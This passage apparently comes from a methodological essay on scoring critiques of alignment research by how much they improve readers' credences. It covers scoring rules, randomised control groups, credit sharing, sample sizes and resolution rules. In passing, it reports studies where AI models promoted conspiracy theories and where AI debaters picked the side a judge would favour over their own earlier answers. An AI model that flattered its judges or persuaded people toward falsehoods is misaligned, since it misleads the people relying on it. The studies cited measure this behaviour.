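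For a single shift on a yes-or-no question, the Brier and log gains always have the same sign, but a critic's total can be positive under one rule and negative under the other. Suppose a critic moves one reader from 0.70 to 0.45 on a claim that proves false, and another from 0.05 to 0.01 on a claim that proves true. The critic's total is +0.21 under the Brier rule and −1.00 under the log rule. The organisers should choose the main rule before they know any outcomes, so that they can't pick the one that favours a critic they like. The Brier rule seems the better default for disputes like the one about the probe, where most credences lie between 0.05 and 0.95 and the noise is large. Both rules also work for soft outcomes between 0 and 1.

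### Where the gain misleads

A sound critique can receive a negative score when the less likely outcome occurs. Suppose 0.45 was exactly the right credence on the evidence available, and the probe passes. The critic gets a log gain of −0.442 for excellent work, and this will happen on 45% of such claims. With shifts of this size, a critic whose readers always end up at the right credence needs about 60 independent resolved claims before the average gain is twice its standard error. With 10-point shifts ending near 0.50, the critic needs about 400. Recruiting more readers greatly reduces the noise in the shift but not the noise from the outcome, because all the readers of one critique share the same outcome.

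Averaging over more claims doesn't always correct the penalty for exposing a real flaw in the argument for a true claim. The reader in the example thinks the probe has a 0.4 chance of passing if the argument for it is unsound. If that figure is right, the critic scores negatively on the 40% of such claims that come true but positively on average. But researchers often offer bad arguments for true claims. If 65% of the claims with unsound arguments turn out true, readers who fall from 0.70 to 0.45 make their credences worse, and the average Brier gain is −0.0375. A critic who never misidentifies a flaw would then look harmful, and scoring more claims would only make that conclusion look more certain.

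This is partly the fault of readers who reject a claim because an argument for it was refuted. The best remedy is to score the critic on a second question that depends on the disputed step, such as the one with honest and lying prompts of the same form.

A correct critique has a gain of zero if the reader ignores it. If the probe fails, the same critique would have had a gain of +0.606 with a reader who took it seriously, so the score doesn't reflect any of the critique's potential value.

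Partial neglect is probably more common, and it inflates the shifts produced by weak critiques relative to those produced by strong ones. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in a controlled experiment, and in data from betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If a strong critique should take readers from 0.70 to 0.45 but takes them only to 0.65, a fifth of the way, the expected Brier gain is 36% of what it should have been. A weak critique that warrants a 5-point shift but produces a 15-point one has a negative expected gain, −0.0075, even though its point was correct. Both kinds of critique would score higher if readers judged the strength of evidence more accurately.

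### A check before the outcome

While a question is open, the organisers can't calculate a gain, but they can check whether the readers' shifts make sense as a group. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, base such a check on two quantities. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in credence. Uncertainty at credence *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 0.50 and zero at 0 and 1. For a Bayesian, someone who updates by the laws of probability, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, so people who keep changing their minds should, on average, be getting more certain.

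The proof takes one line. For a change from *b* to *a*, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(*a* − *b*)² − [*b*(1 − *b*) − *a*(1 − *a*)] = (2*b* − 1)(*b* − *a*).

A Bayesian can't expect their credence to move in a particular direction, because if they expected it to end up lower, they would already have lowered it. The average of *b* − *a* is therefore zero, and so is the average of the whole expression.

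Suppose ten readers start with a credence of 0.70 and each read a critique. If five fall to 0.45 and five find the critique so weak that they rise to 0.95, the average movement is 0.0625, and average uncertainty drops by the same amount, from 0.21 to 0.1475. If all ten fall to 0.45, movement is still 0.0625, but uncertainty rises by 0.0375, so the excess movement is 0.10 per reader. Ten readers of one critique may well all move together, because they have seen the same evidence. But if they all fall after critique after critique, they could have predicted the falls, and reasonable readers must sometimes be more confident in the claim after reading a critique.

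Frankel and Kamenica show that this equality also holds for measures other than squares. Every measure of uncertainty that comes from a decision problem has its own matching measure of movement, and mixing the pairs breaks the equality. The square of the shift matches *p*(1 − *p*), and the log rule's divergence matches entropy, information theory's measure of uncertainty. In both cases, the movement is the gain the reader expects after reading the critique, so the check compares how much readers think they have learned with how much surer they have become.

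Excess movement among a critic's readers has several possible causes. The readers may be overreacting to the critic, which is what the organisers most want to know. Or they may have started out overconfident, in which case the critic is helping them and the gains will eventually be positive. The check can't distinguish these two causes, because it only shows that the earlier and later credences are inconsistent. The critic may also choose unusually weak claims to attack, so that the existence of a critique is itself evidence against the claim. The organisers can rule this out by telling readers, before they give their first credence, that a critique exists but not who wrote it.

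Comparing critics who share the same readers is more informative than looking at one critic alone. Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty justified. People who moved a lot on one event tended to move a lot on others, so excess movement is partly a personal trait. On the betting exchange Betfair, price movement nearly equaled the reduction in uncertainty once the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise. If a group of readers shows 20% excess movement with most critics and 60% with one, that critic's work deserves a closer look.

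Augenblick and Rabin's rule of thumb is that total movement should be at least 3 for this check, which takes 48 shifts of 25 points or 1,200 shifts of 5 points. The shifts should also come from many different critiques, because the statistical test assumes independent observations.

Noise is a bigger obstacle. Random error in the first credence adds twice its variance to the excess. Sundh and colleagues' data implied a standard deviation of 0.16 for repeated answers near 0.70, which would add about 0.05 per shift, almost as much as the movement of a 25-point shift. Augenblick and Rabin doubted that noise could explain their 20%, because it would have to spread 95% of a person's reports over nearly half the scale. But the repeated answers in Sundh and colleagues' experiment were spread at least that widely. Noise is probably smaller when the two credences are half an hour apart, but the organisers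 should measure it in readers who saw no critique. The drift towards the middle of the scale that Epstein found in repeated surveys would also appear as excess movement.

The test doesn't detect some failures. At a starting credence of 0.50, the factor 2*b* − 1 is zero, so no shift from there counts as excess, however absurd. A reader who ignores every critique passes, because their credences never move and their uncertainty never falls. A reader whom a clever critic misleads equally often in both directions can also pass, because credences can be perfectly consistent with one another and still be wrong about the world.

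## Separating the critique's effect from other causes

In the probe example, a reader's credence fell from 0.70 before the critique to 0.45 after it, but the record doesn't show that the critique caused the fall. Stating a credence prompts people to think about the claim again, and a reader may notice a weakness in the probe without any help. Readers also see new results and talk to colleagues in the weeks before they give the delayed credence. A reader who knows that the organisers are studying critiques may guess that they expect a fall and report a lower credence to please them.

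Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, count a change of opinion as persuasion only if it is more than random error in the answers and comes from contact with other people. They studied nearly 3,000 people at town hall meetings on the US budget, where the organisers assigned people to tables at random. When people choose their own seats, they tend to sit with others like themselves, which makes it hard to tell influence from similarity. Critiques have the same problem, because the researchers who open a critique of the probe may be the ones who already doubted it.

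Guessing what the organisers want seems to have little effect on how people answer surveys. Mummolo and Peterson, in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, told randomly chosen participants what the researchers hoped to find. Across five experimental designs and more than 12,000 people, this didn't change the results. But those participants were strangers answering online, and a researcher whose colleague wrote the critique has stronger reasons to please that colleague, or to resist.

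### Assigning readers by lot

The remedy is to give different texts to similar readers:

1. The organisers recruit readers who haven't seen the critique and record their credences.
2. They draw lots to decide whether each reader gets the critique, a text of the same length that rewords points the readers already know, or nothing.
3. They record every reader's credence again after the same interval.
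4. When the question resolves, they calculate each reader's gain and compare the averages of the three groups.

Suppose every reader starts at 0.70 and all the readers in a group end at the same credence. The Brier gains might then be:

| Group | Credence after | Gain if the probe fails | Gain if the probe passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.68 | +0.028 | −0.012 |
| Reworded known points | 0.62 | +0.106 | −0.054 |
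| Critique | 0.45 | +0.288 | −0.213 |

If the probe fails, the critique deserves credit for 0.288 − 0.106 = 0.182, not the full 0.288. The starting credence cancels out, leaving the gain for a move from 0.62 to 0.45. Changes in the group that reads nothing come from second thoughts, outside news and any drift along the scale. The group that reads the reworded points also spends ten minutes reading someone else's doubts. If the critic has only repeated the caveats in the team's own paper, this group's credence will fall about as much as that of the critique's readers, and the critic will score almost nothing.

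Experiments on AI persuasion often use an unrelated conversation as the comparison. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), an AI model argued with people about a conspiracy theory they believed, while a control group talked to it about firefighters, the medical system, or cats and dogs. Belief fell by 14.6 points out of 100 after the argument and by 1.4 in the control group. The control topic was chosen at random, so the comparison didn't depend on the quirks of any one topic. Organisers could similarly commission several versions of the reworded text.

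*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) also needed a control because half of its policy topics concerned chatbots, and merely using a chatbot might have changed people's views on those topics. As the control, a quarter of its 4,088 participants chatted with a model about travel while the rest discussed policy with it. An AI system's critique of a claim about AI systems raises the same difficulty, because a fluent critique may change what readers think such systems can do.

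Asking readers for a first credence makes the comparison much more precise, although with random assignment the organisers could compare the final credences alone. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, cite an earlier estimate that detecting a small effect takes about 1,000 people with only a final answer and between 200 and 600 with both answers. People who have stated an opinion may stick to it to look consistent, but in the paper's own experiments on 13,163 people, asking first weakened the effects only slightly. Organisers who want to check for this can ask a few readers for the final credence alone.

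The comparison fails if more readers drop out of one group than the other. A tedious critique may drive away the readers it didn't convince, making it look more effective than it is. In one of the experiments in *Just the Facts*, about 5% of people left during the full argument and 2% during the control conversation. Costello and colleagues repeated the analysis assuming that no one who left had changed their mind, and still found an effect. The same assumption would suit experiments that score critiques.

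Alignment researchers are also few and talk to one another, so colleagues who weren't given the critique will soon hear its main point from those who were. This affects the delayed credence but not the immediate one. To reduce the problem, the organisers can randomly assign whole teams instead of individuals, though teammates' credences will then move together, and each team will provide less evidence than the same number of independent readers. The organisers can also offer the critique to everyone after recording the last credence, so that nobody misses a warning for long.

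A study needs fewer readers if each one serves in every group. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people ten quiz questions and randomly decided, separately for each question, whether a persuader should argue for the right or the wrong answer. Each of 30 alignment researchers could likewise read the critique of one claim, reworded points about another and nothing about a third. But one text may affect how they read the next. Quiz takers who had confidently rejected a wrong answer from an AI persuader followed its later advice less often.

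### Making the critic argue the other side

Random assignment shows that a critique shifted readers' credences, but the shift could be due to rhetoric. To check, the organisers can have the same critic write two texts of equal length, one arguing that the probe will pass and one arguing that it will fail, and randomly assign one to each reader. The test later shows which text was right. If readers moved equally far toward whichever conclusion they read, the critic has shown persuasive power rather than insight.

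Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison with conspiracy theories in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They chose people who were unsure about a theory and had the same AI model argue for it with some and against it with others. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1 points. The sizes of the two shifts did not differ significantly.

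Starting with unsure people gave the model equal room in both directions. The probe's readers start at 0.70, so the text that argues for a pass would have to be more persuasive than the critique to move them the same number of points. Odds are a better measure. The critique divides the reader's odds by about 2.9, and an equally strong text on the other side would multiply them by 2.9, which takes the reader to 0.87. A rise of 25 points, to 0.95, would require multiplying the odds by 8.

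Organisers can summarise a critic by the average movement in readers' log odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) when the assigned side was right and the average when it was wrong. The last column of the table below shows the average Brier gain if readers start at 0.50 and a coin toss decides which side the critic argues.

| Critic | Movement when right | Movement when wrong | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
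| X | 1.05 | 1.05 | −0.058 |
| Y | 0.80 | 0.20 | +0.051 |

Critic X persuades readers more than Critic Y does, whether arguing for the right answer or the wrong one, and readers would do better to ignore X. Critic Y moves readers less, but mostly when Y has a true point to make.

This test can be unfair to a critic who argues either side well but knows which one is right. Given the choice, such a critic would argue for the right side, and readers would benefit. The organisers should therefore record the critic's own credence before assigning a side, and also score critiques for which the critic chose the side. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) took the first of these steps in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, where human persuaders answered each question before learning which answer to defend. The persuaders were least successful when defending false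 answers they themselves disbelieved.

A critic who is free to choose a side shouldn't know what the readers think. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) described the judge to AI models and let them pick a side. The models tended to pick the side the judge would like, even when it contradicted their own earlier answers.

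The organisers also have to decide whether the text arguing for the wrong answer may include invented evidence. In the conspiracy experiments, requiring the model to use only accurate information made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting the theories. Human critics usually write for colleagues who can check their facts, so requiring accuracy makes the comparison more realistic. It tests whether a critic can mislead through selection and emphasis alone. Allowing invented evidence is more useful for judging how much damage an AI critic could do if nobody checked its work.

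Comparing a critique to a defence is also a problem because readers at 0.70 have probably heard the case for the probe already, so a defence may move them little, however well the critic writes. The critic could instead attack two claims, one that an unpublished experiment has confirmed and one that it has refuted. Both texts are then critiques, and the critique of the confirmed claim is on the side known to be wrong. This requires settled results that neither the readers nor the critic know, and such results are rare.

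Someone must eventually tell readers which text was written on request. The participants in these experiments received a correction after their final answers. Researchers who might act on a false critique should get a correction just as quickly, which means giving up on measuring their credence later for that text.

### Hiding the author and evening out the style

The reader in the example saw the critique without its author's name. Suppose another randomly chosen group sees the critique with a respected name on it, and their credence falls to 0.38 instead of 0.45. The extra drop of 7 points is the effect of authority. It isn't necessarily a mistake, because a critic's record is evidence about the critic's next claim. If the probe fails, the readers who saw the name will have the larger gain. A laboratory should show the name if it wants to know how critiques work in practice, and hide it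 if it wants to grade the argument.

Removing the name doesn't always hide the author. Jones and colleagues called every persuader "an advisor", but 94% of the people who had talked to an AI model identified it as one. Its messages were about four times as long as the human ones. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) also didn't tell people whether their partner was human, and disabled copying and pasting so human persuaders couldn't pass off AI text as their own. In a small field, readers may recognise a colleague by a favourite example. The form should ask readers to guess the author, so the organisers can check whether those who guessed correctly moved their credences further.

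Standardising the style removes more of these clues. An editor could rewrite each critique to 400 words in neutral language, with the critic's confidence stated as a number. The critic should then confirm that the argument is intact. Confident wording is a good candidate for removal because Liu and colleagues found that words such as "completely" and "totally" were associated with greater persuasion, and that they partly accounted for one AI model's advantage over people. This doesn't prove that the words themselves persuade, because they may accompany other features of a text that do.

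Length is easier to test directly. In *Just the Facts*, telling the model to be brief cut its side of the conversation from about 1,200 words to 600 without detectably weakening the effect. Telling it to persuade without facts or reasoning reduced the effect from 10.9 points to 3.8. These results suggest that content matters more than volume. But the comparisons could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points, more than half of the full effect, so they could easily have missed smaller effects of style.

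The organisers can form four groups by using two versions of the critique and showing or hiding the critic's name on each. They can then estimate the effects of style and authority separately and check whether a famous name makes confident wording more persuasive. But if an editor makes a muddled critique clearer while rewriting it, its score partly reflects the editor's work.

### Dividing credit between critiques

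An important claim usually receives more than one critique. Suppose critique A argues that the new model family represents falsehood differently, and critique B points out that all the lies in the training data came from one role-play template. Readers start with a credence of 0.70 that the probe will work. It falls to 0.45 among those who see only A, 0.50 among those who see only B, and 0.40 among those who see both. If the probe fails, the total Brier gain from reading both is 0.33, and each critic's share of that gain depends on which critique the readers saw first.

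| Order | Credences | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.70, 0.45, 0.40 | 0.2875 | 0.0425 |
| B, then A | 0.70, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.0900 | 0.2400 |
| Average | | 0.18875 | 0.14125 |

The averages in the last row are the critics' Shapley values. A contributor's Shapley value is the amount they add when they join, averaged over every possible order of joining. The values always add up to the total, and two critiques with the same effect in every order get the same credit. In the example by Schoenebeck and colleagues, the third of three equally good reports earned the most, but all three would earn the same if their scores were averaged over orders.

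To calculate these values, the organisers need readers who see the critiques in each order and state a credence after each one. Detecting a 5-point shift takes 85 readers per group, so two critiques require 170 readers. Five critiques have 120 possible orders and would require 10,200. If the reading order does not matter, one group for each combination of critiques is enough, but five critiques still require 31 groups, or 2,635 readers.

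A less demanding method is to give each reader all the critiques in a random order and average how far each critique moved readers' credences toward the later answer. With five critiques and 40 readers, most of the 120 possible orders never occur, which makes the estimate noisier but still right on average. Readers also get tired and may be skimming by the fifth critique.

The order can affect where readers end up as well as who gets the credit. Carro and colleagues found that the second speaker had an advantage in debates where the speakers took turns, since the second could answer the first and had the last word. Critics who write without seeing each other's work can't answer each other, and showing each order to the same number of readers gives each critic the last word equally often. But if B is a reply to A, putting B first makes no sense, which is why Carro and colleagues couldn't swap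 the arguments in their turn-taking debates. The organisers then have to credit B with whatever it adds after A.

Shapley values also reward a critic for publishing the same point twice. If two critics make an identical point, each gets half of its gain. If one of them publishes it again under another name, there are three identical critiques and that critic gets two-thirds. The organisers should merge duplicates before dividing the credit.

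### How many questions it takes

Because even a sound critique can get a negative gain, the organisers need many outcomes to find out whether a critic usually improves readers' credences. The calculation is short if every critique moves readers from 0.70 to 0.45 and 0.45 is correct, so that 45% of such claims come true. The log gain is +0.606 when a claim is false and −0.442 when it is true, which gives

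mean = 0.55 × 0.606 − 0.45 × 0.442 = 0.135

standard deviation = (0.606 + 0.442) × √(0.55 × 0.45) = 0.52.

By the usual 5% standard, the average gain has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero. To clear that bar 80% of the time (80% power), the true mean has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors out. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions *n*, so

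*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation / mean)² ≈ 118.

The earlier figure of 60 questions would make the average gain exactly twice its standard error, so a study of that size would detect the critic's skill only about half the time.

For a shift from 0.50 to 0.55, the mean log gain is 0.55 × 0.0953 − 0.45 × 0.1054 = 0.0050 and the standard deviation is 0.0998. The organisers therefore need about 3,100 questions.

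| Shift | Mean log gain | Standard deviation | Questions, log rule | Questions, Brier rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 to 0.45 | 0.135 | 0.52 | 118 | 124 |
| 0.95 to 0.80 | 0.140 | 0.62 | 156 | 223 |
| 0.70 to 0.60 | 0.023 | 0.22 | 720 | 750 |
| 0.50 to 0.55 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 3,100 | 3,100 |

Under the Brier rule, the number of questions needed is proportional to *a*(1 − *a*) divided by the square of the shift, where *a* is the final credence. Halving the shift roughly quadruples the number. A study of a single critic who changes credences by 5 points would need too many questions to be feasible.

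The estimate of 118 questions is optimistic because it assumes that readers end at exactly the right credence. If half of the claims come true instead of 45%, the mean log gain falls to 0.082 and the number of questions needed rises to about 320. The control group also raises the number, to about 265, because the critique's effect is then the difference between 0.62, where readers of the reworded points end, and 0.45. Many questions also stay open for years. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, 38 of 172 questions have outcomes so far. At that rate, the organisers would have to open about 530 questions to have 118 outcomes after the same wait.

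### Why more readers don't replace more questions

Suppose 100 readers of one critique all lower their credence that the probe will pass from 0.70 to 0.45, and the probe fails. Each reader's log gain is +0.606. A standard error calculated from those 100 gains would be zero, as if the critic's skill were certain. But if the probe had passed, all 100 gains would have been −0.442. The readers share one outcome, so they provide one observation of whether the critic was right.

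In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives the clustered standard error as the standard correction for tests of language models, where several questions may concern the same passage. It treats scores within a group as separate observations if they are unrelated, and as a single observation if they are perfectly correlated. On real tests, it was up to three times as large as the uncorrected error. When scoring critiques, the organisers should treat all the readers of one question as a cluster.

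Extra readers reduce the noise in readers' answers. If that noise gives gains a standard deviation of 0.52 within a question, equal to the standard deviation from the outcomes, then 80% power requires 236 questions with one reader per question, 130 with ten, and 119 with 100. No number of readers will bring it below 118. Ten is probably enough for estimating the gain, and further effort should go into finding more questions. Large groups of readers are more useful for measuring the shift itself, for example when comparing named and anonymous versions of a critique, because that comparison doesn't depend on the outcome.

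When a study has few questions, a single one can change its conclusion, even with many participants. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people to forecast six events with help from one of two advanced AI assistants or a weaker one. One advanced assistant used good forecasting practice and the other had instructions to be overconfident. Both improved accuracy by roughly a quarter compared with the weaker model. When one unusual question was excluded, the improvement was 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the overconfident one, so the experiment left unclear whether the quality of the advice mattered.

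The outcomes of different questions can also be correlated. Ten claims about whether lie-detecting probes transfer between model families may all depend on whether those families represent falsehood similarly. If they do, a critic who doubts transfer will be wrong ten times for the same reason. *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of AI forecasting, treats its questions as independent and acknowledges that this could make its results look more certain than they are if accuracy is correlated within a topic. It reduces this problem by drawing questions from many fields, but a programme confined to alignment research can't spread its questions as widely.

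When questions come in groups of *m* and the gains within a group have correlation *ρ*, the organisers need 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times as many questions as they would if the gains were independent. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so 118 questions become 260. It helps if each group mixes claims that a given discovery would make true with claims it would make false, because a critic who attacks all of them then can't gain or lose on every claim.

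### Pooling critics and questions

Comparing critics takes far fewer questions if they attack the same claims. Suppose critic A takes readers from 0.70 to 0.45, critic B takes them only to 0.55, and 0.45 is the correct credence. On shared questions, the organisers can subtract B's log gain from A's on each question, which removes much of the luck. They then need about 780 questions to show that A is better, compared with about 7,300 per critic if each works on a separate set. Miller recommends such paired differences for comparing language models, because models tend to find the same questions hard. Critics who push in the same direction have even more in common, since the same result helps or hurts both.

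With many critics, some will look good by chance. Four critics make six pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level gives up to a 26% chance of at least one false positive. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) reports about 19% in a simulation, and proposes analysing all the language models together with a random-effects model, which treats each one's skill as a draw from a common distribution and estimates how widely skill varies.

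Applied to critics, this approach pulls short records towards the average. Suppose critics' true mean log gains have an average of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and one critic averages 0.30 over ten questions. The standard error of that record is 0.52/√10, or 0.16, which is much larger than the differences between critics, so the best estimate of this critic's true mean is only about 0.12. Ten questions therefore provide almost no evidence about who is exceptional. But if 24 such critics each attack ten different and independent claims, the organisers have 240 outcomes. That gives them 80% power to detect an average improvement in readers' credences from critics of this kind, even allowing for the differences between critics. A laboratory could therefore find out whether to use an AI critic at all long before it could rank its human critics.

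## Deciding that a dispute is resolved

Someone has to decide that each of the 240 questions is settled before the organisers can count its outcome. Resolving a yes-or-no question to the wrong answer reverses the sign of every gain that depends on it. Research disputes tend to end when someone runs an experiment, when a method keeps failing and people stop working on it, or when most experts come to agree. Each kind of ending needs a different resolution rule.

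### An experiment

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested whether AI tools speed up experienced programmers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI.

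METR collected forecasts first. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. 34 economics experts and 54 machine learning experts, who had read a detailed description of the trial, predicted cuts of 39% and 38% respectively. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20%, so asking them would have given the wrong answer.

Only the critique was missing. Suppose a sceptic had lowered an economist's credence that AI would save time in this trial from 0.90 to 0.75. The log gain would have been ln(0.25/0.10) = +0.92. To produce that score without argument, the question would have had to read something like this:

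> In METR's randomised trial of AI tools available between February and June 2025, will the main estimate show that allowing AI reduced the time developers took?

Without the words "main estimate", a question about whether the slowdown would exceed 25% would have had two defensible answers. The tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder. METR's main analysis corrected for this and gave a slowdown of 19%, while a simple comparison of average times gives 34%.

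The dates matter even more. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks with AI took 18% less time for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR also called the data unreliable, because some developers had refused to take part so they wouldn't have to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates.

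A survey that METR (2026) published in May doesn't settle the matter either. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. The trial measured a slowdown during a period that includes March 2025, but the survey covered different people and these estimates concern value, not speed, so both can be right. Respondents also said that AI had made them faster, by a median factor of three. But METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perception and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, which is a reason to be cautious about all these answers.

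None of this overturns the 2025 result, which was about the tools of early 2025. If the question had just asked whether AI tools speed up experienced developers, the organisers would have resolved it as "no" in July 2025 and faced demands to change it to "yes" seven months later. That change would turn the sceptic's score from +0.92 to −0.18. Most claims about what "current models" can or can't do are open to the same kind of reversal.

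### A method that fails

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands or millions. Researchers hoped that each feature would match a concept people recognise, so that they could tell what the model was representing. In 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published large sparse autoencoders or results from them.

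In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for sparse autoencoders and said it would give basic research on them a lower priority. The team had tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request missing from the training data. An ordinary linear probe on the model's internal activity was almost perfect. Probes that used only a few autoencoder features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar requests. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared the two approaches on 113 datasets that year and also found no consistent advantage for sparse autoencoders.

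These tests are good evidence against the claim that autoencoder features make better probes. The change of priorities adds little evidence, because a team may drop a method that works when something else works better or takes fewer resources, and may keep one that doesn't because it has already built the software. DeepMind's team still expected sparse autoencoders to be useful for exploring what a model represents. Later in 2025, Peng, Movva and colleagues argued that the negative results concern concepts researchers can already name, and that the method is strongest at finding concepts nobody has thought to look for. That December, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a large new collection of sparse autoencoders and related tools, which would have been hard to explain for an adjudicator who had treated the March announcement as a refutation.

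A loss of interest therefore shouldn't count as a refutation. A usable question would have named the test:

> Will a probe restricted to sparse-autoencoder features beat a linear probe trained on the same examples at detecting types of harmful requests that those examples don't include, in the first such comparison Google DeepMind publishes by 31 December 2025?

This dispute resolves as "no". A critic who argued that simple probes would win gets a positive gain. One who called the whole method a dead end gets the same gain for the same shift in researchers' credences, but nothing for the larger claim, which remains open.

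Some claims have no single decisive test. Supporters of a method can always say that the next version will work, so the rule for resolving the dispute needs a deadline and a minimum amount of effort. For example, the claim that the method works could count as false if three independent teams have published serious attempts by the deadline and none has succeeded. With fewer than three attempts, the question would be void.

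### Agreement among experts

Complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory problems require, had worked with the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) for 27 years when AI refuted it. ETH is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of a group of true-or-false variables meets every condition in a list. Each condition mentions three variables and holds if at least one has the required value. Trying all the settings of *n* variables takes about 2^*n* steps. Better algorithms existed, but under ETH every algorithm needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some constant *c* above zero. Under a stronger version, SETH, the possible saving on 2^*n* shrinks to almost nothing as the conditions include more variables.

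Lance Fortnow expressed the common attitude in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch. He granted that nobody could be completely confident of SETH and similar assumptions, but thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. In a later post, *NP is Hard* (2018), he added that the field had seen no major surprises since the early 1990s. The best-known dissenter was Ryan Williams, now at MIT. In *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, he called his disbelief in SETH a minority opinion. He told Peterman in an interview, *MIT Complexity Theorist*, that related problems had algorithms much faster than trying every possibility, and that he saw no good reason why the problem SETH concerns should be an exception. He also defended giving only 80% to the conjecture that P ≠ NP (roughly,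 that some answers are easy to check but hard to find). He said new algorithms had repeatedly surprised him, while proofs that a problem is hard nearly always confirmed what people expected.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm for 3-SAT whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of *n*, which refutes both ETH and SETH. It came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Anthropic published its own refutation, also formalised in Lean, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he considered the matter settled, though he hadn't checked the proof himself. Other researchers had posted simpler proofs by then, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described another a month later.

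Suppose a critic had argued against ETH in 2018 using Williams's point about surprising algorithms, and had lowered a reader's credence in it from 0.95 to 0.80. If the organisers had then resolved the question by expert opinion, they would almost certainly have ruled ETH true, and the log gain would have been ln(0.80/0.95) = −0.17. The correct figure is ln(0.20/0.05) = +1.39. Every critique of ETH that moved a reader would have got a score with the wrong sign.

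Another widely held belief was disproved within a month. The time needed to multiply two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers grows roughly as *n* to some power. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that this power was 2, but OpenAI proved that it is 9/4.

In *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, Barak (2012) warned against too much scepticism about open questions, because refusing to take a position without a proof means ignoring all the other evidence. That evidence, including expert opinion, is a good reason to hold a high credence in ETH but a much weaker reason to record ETH as true, since a resolution is supposed to be final, whereas a credence can change with the next result.

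The agreement about ETH was also fragile, because it rested largely on nobody having found a fast enough algorithm, and one algorithm was enough to end it. "Nobody has broken this monitoring scheme" is similar evidence in AI alignment. Agreement is more trustworthy when experts have reached it through separate positive results, such as several successful replications.

Counting the papers that assume a claim would overstate how many people believe it. Russell Impagliazzo, who helped introduce both hypotheses, told Williams that they had deliberately avoided the word "conjecture" to get people thinking about something more controversial. The abstract for *A Tutorial on the Likely Worst-Case Complexities of NP-Complete Problems*, an Institute for Advanced Study talk, notes that the hypotheses have many consequences whether they are true or false.

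Polls measure belief more directly, but only if everyone understands the question the same way. CaML, a research group, polled 15 alignment researchers and readers of an online forum on statements such as "Benchmarks will become useless due to eval awareness" (models' ability to tell when someone is testing them). One commenter couldn't answer without knowing how many benchmarks, by when and how useless. The commenter's answer could have ranged from strong disagreement to strong agreement, depending on the definitions.

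For ETH, a sound rule would have ignored opinion:

> The question resolves false if someone publishes an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in 2^o(n) time, with a computer-checked proof and confirmation from an independent specialist that the checked statement is the intended one. It resolves true if someone proves, to the same standard, that no such algorithm exists. Otherwise the question stays open.

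The specialist checks the theorem statement because a computer may verify a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Gasarch raises this risk in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026). Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, made this check and found that the Lean statement matches the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH. He also calculated that the algorithm is no better than trying every setting unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. A question about whether anyone would solve real 3-SAT problems faster would still be open.

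### Claims that prove partly true

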